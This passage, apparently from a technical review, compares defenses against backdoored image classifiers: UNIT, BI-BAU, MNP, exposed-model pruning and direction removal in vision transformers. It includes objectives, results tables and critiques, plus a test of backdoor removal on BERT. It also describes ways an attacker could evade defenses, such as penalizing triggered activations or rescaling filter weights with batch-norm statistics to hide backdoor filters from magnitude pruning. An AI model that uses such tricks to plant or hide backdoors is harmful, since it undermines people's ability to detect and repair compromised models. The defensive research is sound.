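| Trojan | 2.17 | 4.67 | 5.29 | 2.48 |
| Refool | 6.63 | 23.89 | 74.80 | 7.95 |
| Instagram | 4.98 | 12.03 | 78.40 | 7.17 |
| DFST | 4.02 | 8.62 | 76.58 | 34.76 |
| Adap-Blend | 15.03 | 39.93 | 78.69 | 57.76 |

Over these six attacks, ASR averages 5.6 percent with caps and 15.2 percent with zeroing, and caps also keep slightly more clean accuracy. This supports preserving part of a neuron's response. Zeroing probably reaches the 2-point limit on accuracy loss sooner, which leaves the caps looser.

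Cheng and colleagues also offer RNP's results on Refool as evidence of hybrid neurons. As they raised RNP's pruning threshold, clean accuracy and the ASR fell together, and they concluded that no threshold could remove this backdoor without a large loss of clean accuracy. That cannot be true of every Refool network, because in Zhu and colleagues' tests RNP nearly removed the attack and lost less than two points of clean accuracy. A poor ranking of the neurons could also have made clean accuracy and the ASR fall together.

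UNIT is weaker against clean-label attacks such as Narcissus and COMBAT, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that these attacks change activations too little for the caps to stop them. Clean accuracy fell by about 4 points with both attacks. With only 50 clean images, UNIT left Adap-Blend's ASR at 58.57 percent.

UNIT can also exceed its accuracy budget. It allows a loss of 2 points, but a healthy ResNet-18 lost 2.83 points on CIFAR-10. Five other healthy networks each lost less than 2 points. Some overshoot is expected because UNIT checks the budget on a few hundred images.

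An attacker might try to evade UNIT by keeping triggered activations low. Cheng and colleagues tested this only with BadNets, training networks with a penalty on the difference between clean and triggered activations. Even with the strongest penalty, UNIT reduced the ASR to 0.90 percent.

### BI-BAU: changing weights while protecting the clean task

BI-BAU (Zhu et al., 2026) retrains the network on altered images with their correct labels. Ideally, the backdoored network would assign each altered image the attacker's label, while a clean network would still classify it correctly. The defender has no clean network, so BI-BAU uses the network under repair instead and alternates between improving the images and improving the network.

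Write θ_b for the backdoored weights, θ for the current weights and d for the difference between them. For a clean image x with label y, BI-BAU looks for the alteration δ that maximizes

−CE(f(x + δ; θ_b), t) − λ₁ · K + λ₂ · P

The first term rewards images that the backdoored network classifies as the target label t. K penalizes changes to what the image shows, as measured with the current network. P rewards changes to the network's internal features that point in the backdoor's direction and are nearly orthogonal to the image's ordinary features. If the defender doesn't know the target label, the first term becomes CE(f(x + δ; θ_b), y), which rewards any misclassification.

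BI-BAU then updates the weights to minimize

CE(f(x; θ), y) + CE(f(x + δ; θ), y) + γ₁ / (1 + dᵀF_u d) + γ₂ · dᵀF_c d

The first two terms are the losses on clean and altered images. The Fisher information matrices F_u and F_c estimate how strongly each weight affects the network's predictions on altered and clean images, respectively. The third term shrinks as the weights important to the backdoor move away from their old values. The fourth uses elastic weight consolidation, which limits forgetting by penalizing changes to weights important for clean images.

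If a weight has a Fisher value of 10 on altered images and 0.1 on clean ones, moving it by 0.5 reduces the fraction in the third term from 1 to 1/(1 + 10 × 0.25), or about 0.29, and adds only 0.025 to the penalty in the fourth, before multiplying by γ₁ and γ₂. If the values are reversed, the same move reduces the fraction only to 0.98 and adds 2.5 to the penalty. If both values are 10, the fraction falls to 0.29 but the penalty rises by 2.5, so a shared weight creates the same conflict as a shared neuron. BI-BAU allows more room for compromise, because it can adjust a weight slightly and treat the hundreds of weights in one filter differently.

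The table gives clean accuracy and ASR, in percent, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 clean images.

| Attack | No defense | BI-BAU, target label known | BI-BAU, target label unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refool | 91.25 / 99.30 | 87.41 / 3.80 | 87.24 / 4.10 |
| SIG | 88.81 / 99.44 | 80.36 / 6.26 | 78.29 / 0.51 |
| Narcissus | 91.18 / 99.78 | 83.66 / 15.08 | 82.30 / 2.24 |

BI-BAU removed the Refool, SIG and Narcissus backdoors without knowing the target label, whereas ANP, EP, RNP and CLP had all left Narcissus with an attack success rate above 50 percent. But BI-BAU reduced clean accuracy by 4.0 points for Refool, 10.5 for SIG and 8.9 for Narcissus, an average of 7.8. The average loss was 2.3 points for the other five attacks that Zhu and colleagues tested, and 4.31 points over all eight.

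Zhu and colleagues expected a larger loss of clean accuracy where the clean and backdoor tasks overlap, and they prioritized removing the backdoor. To test this further, they trained two networks in which triggered images had nearly the same internal features as ordinary images of the target class. BI-BAU reduced the attack success rates to 2.30 and 9.60 percent, but clean accuracy fell by 17.6 points on average, to about 75 percent.

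Overlap does not explain every large loss. On a vision transformer, whose design differs greatly from ResNet-18's, BI-BAU lowered clean accuracy by 22.3 points for Blend but only 3.0 points for Refool. Yet in the ResNet-18 networks that Zhang and colleagues measured, Blend had less overlap than Refool, with a larger angle between the backdoor and clean gradients.

BI-BAU's main advantage over pruning may be that its repairs last. After the retuning attack briefly retrained the models, the average ASR over ten backdoor attacks was 12.48 percent for BI-BAU, 51.35 percent for ANP and 52.98 percent for RNP. BI-BAU did worst against SIG, where the ASR returned to 33.77 percent.

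With its full objective, BI-BAU kept a clean accuracy of 84.16 percent over four attacks. Without the terms that protect the clean task (K and the fourth term of the weight update), accuracy fell to 80.82 percent. Without P and the third term, which target the backdoor, accuracy rose to 87.08 percent, but the attack success rate after retuning also rose, from 5.50 to 74.62 percent.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that BI-BAU could fail if the backdoor and the clean task are extremely similar. They designed it for image networks and models that match images with text, and have not tested it on language models.

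### Choosing the neurons better

Pruning has advantages that these methods lack. It is simple and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. A defender can list the deleted neurons, restore any one of them and measure what it contributes to clean accuracy. BI-BAU can change every weight in the network, so the defender has no short list of changes to inspect. UNIT leaves the weights unchanged, but its caps have to stay in place because removing them restores the backdoored network.

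Pruning can also lose less clean accuracy when the backdoor is easy to isolate. On the five CIFAR-10 attacks other than Refool, SIG and Narcissus, RNP removed the backdoors and lost about half as much clean accuracy as BI-BAU. It therefore makes sense to keep pruning but improve how neurons are ranked.

In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) first tested for shared neurons by measuring how much deleting each filter raised the loss on clean images and on triggered images with the attacker's label. Some deletions raised both losses, so those filters contributed to both tasks. This is stronger evidence of sharing than a single angle for the whole network. But pruning has often removed the six attacks they tested (BadNets, Trojan, Blend, label-consistent, input-aware and WaNet), so finding some shared filters doesn't mean that pruning will fail.

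MNP looks for filters with large weights that contribute little to accuracy on clean images. Networks are usually trained with weight decay, which shrinks unneeded weights, so the size of a filter's weights should roughly match its usefulness. A backdoor filter can have larger weights than its contribution to clean accuracy would justify.

MNP first unlearns the clean task, much as RNP does, while also shrinking the weights. It then finds a mask m between 0 and 1 for each filter by minimizing

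L(m) + λ · Σ mₖ‖wₖ‖

where L(m) is the masked network's loss on clean images and ‖wₖ‖ is the length of filter k's weights. With λ at 0.0005, deleting a filter of length 10 lowers the second term by 0.005. MNP will favor deleting it if the loss on clean images rises by less than that. For a filter of length 1, the limit is only 0.0005.

To avoid deleting useful filters, MNP learns a second set of masks on the original network, with values between 1 and 2. Li, Jiang and Yi report that these masks rise for filters that are critical to clean accuracy and barely change for backdoor filters. The objective doesn't guarantee this, since it also rewards enlarging a backdoor filter that has no effect on clean images. MNP adds each filter's two masks and deletes the filters with the lowest totals.

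A pure backdoor filter might have masks of 0.2 and 1.0, while a shared filter might have masks of 0.2 and 1.8. Their totals are 1.2 and 2.0, so MNP deletes the pure one first. This protects clean accuracy, but the backdoor survives if the shared filter alone can activate it.

With 500 clean images, MNP reduced the average ASR of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 to 4.03 percent. The paper reports an average clean-accuracy loss of 2.19 points, but the individual results average 0.7. RNP's printed average ASR of 7.60 percent is also wrong and should be 5.77, which reduces MNP's lead to less than two points.

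MNP left an ASR of 20.40 percent for DFST and 9.72 percent for LIRA. Li, Jiang and Yi didn't test Refool or Narcissus. They deleted 30 filters from every network, which may be too few for some attacks, since EP needed 79 deletions for Refool. MNP also worked less well when the attacker poisoned only 250 images. It lowered the ASR of all-to-all BadNets only from 63.51 to 44.38 percent. It removed most of the single-target BadNets backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points.

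An attacker who supplies the model could also disguise the filter sizes. If the attacker divides a filter's weights by ten, along with the mean and standard deviation that batch normalization stores for it, the filter looks ten times smaller but the network's outputs are essentially unchanged.

*Expose Before You Defend* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extends RNP mainly by letting other defenses start from the network that remains after unlearning. This network is called an "exposed model" because it has lost most of its ordinary abilities but still responds to the trigger. Recover-pruning then follows the rest of RNP. Li, Huang and colleagues also tried exposing the backdoor by training on random labels, pruning clean neurons and perturbing weights, but unlearning worked best overall.

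The table shows averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 500 clean images, with clean accuracy first and then ASR, in percent.

| Defense | Starting from the original network | Starting from the exposed model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 92.20 / 38.29 | 89.69 / 6.88 |
| ANP | 91.92 / 9.61 | 90.91 / 2.73 |
| Recover-pruning | 91.04 / 7.53 | 91.40 / 1.37 |

Fine-tuning improved the most, even though it deletes nothing. Unlearning may make the backdoor neurons active on clean images, which would let fine-tuning change their weights.

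These results don't show that exposure solves the problem of shared neurons. Li, Huang and colleagues' notation allows some overlap between clean and backdoor neurons, but they justify unlearning by arguing that attackers design backdoors to be independent of the clean task. They tested ten attacks, including SIG but not Refool or Narcissus. Recover-pruning reduced SIG's success rate to 0.09 percent in their tests, but in Zhu and colleagues' tests RNP left most of the SIG backdoor in place.

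The method was less successful on text. Li, Huang and colleagues tested six attacks on BERT, a language model, with four datasets. The average ASR after recover-pruning was between 17 and 24 percent. The LWP attack became more successful on three of the datasets, and its ASR rose from 16.17 to 41.47 percent on a set of film reviews.

### Directions instead of neurons

All of these methods except BI-BAU work on one neuron at a time. But a backdoor could depend on a combination of neurons, each of which the network also uses on clean inputs. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) looked for such combinations. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Each layer takes these lists as input and adds its output to them. A feature can be a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many numbers in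 the list, rather than a single number.

To find the backdoor's direction, Karayalçin and colleagues ran pairs of images through the network, identical except for the trigger, and averaged the differences in activations. They scaled the result to length 1, giving r, and removed it from each weight matrix W that writes to the shared list:

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

After this change, no layer can write anything along r.

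Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, the backdoor's direction is (0.6, 0.8), and an ordinary feature's direction is (0.8, −0.6). The directions are at right angles, but each uses both numbers. If the layer outputs (3, 1), the backdoor component is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and the ordinary component is 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. Subtracting 2.6 times the backdoor's direction gives (1.44, −1.08), which has a backdoor component of zero and an ordinary component of 1.8, as before. Setting either of the original numbers to zero instead would change the ordinary component and leave part of the backdoor component.

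Karayalçin and colleagues tested this on 33 backdoored transformers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7 to 6.7 percent, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 82.0 percent. The attack success rate fell below 5 percent in every case except Blend on CIFAR-100. Adding the direction to the activations of clean images made the networks give the attacker's label 93.7 percent of the time, so the direction itself can cause the backdoor behavior.

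This is good evidence that the neuron is not always the best unit of repair, but Karayalçin and colleagues didn't compare their method with deleting individual neurons. It is also unclear how far the result applies to convolutional networks. ReLU acts on each channel separately, which encourages features to align with channels. EP removed BadNets by deleting two neurons, which suggests that features sometimes do align this way. The tests also didn't cover Refool or clean-label attacks such as SIG and Narcissus.

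The method is not yet a usable defense, because finding the direction requires the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues also tried to detect backdoors from a transformer's weights alone by checking whether the early layers write unusually strongly toward one class. This worked well for WaNet and BppAttack and gave borderline results for SSBA, but it failed for patch triggers.
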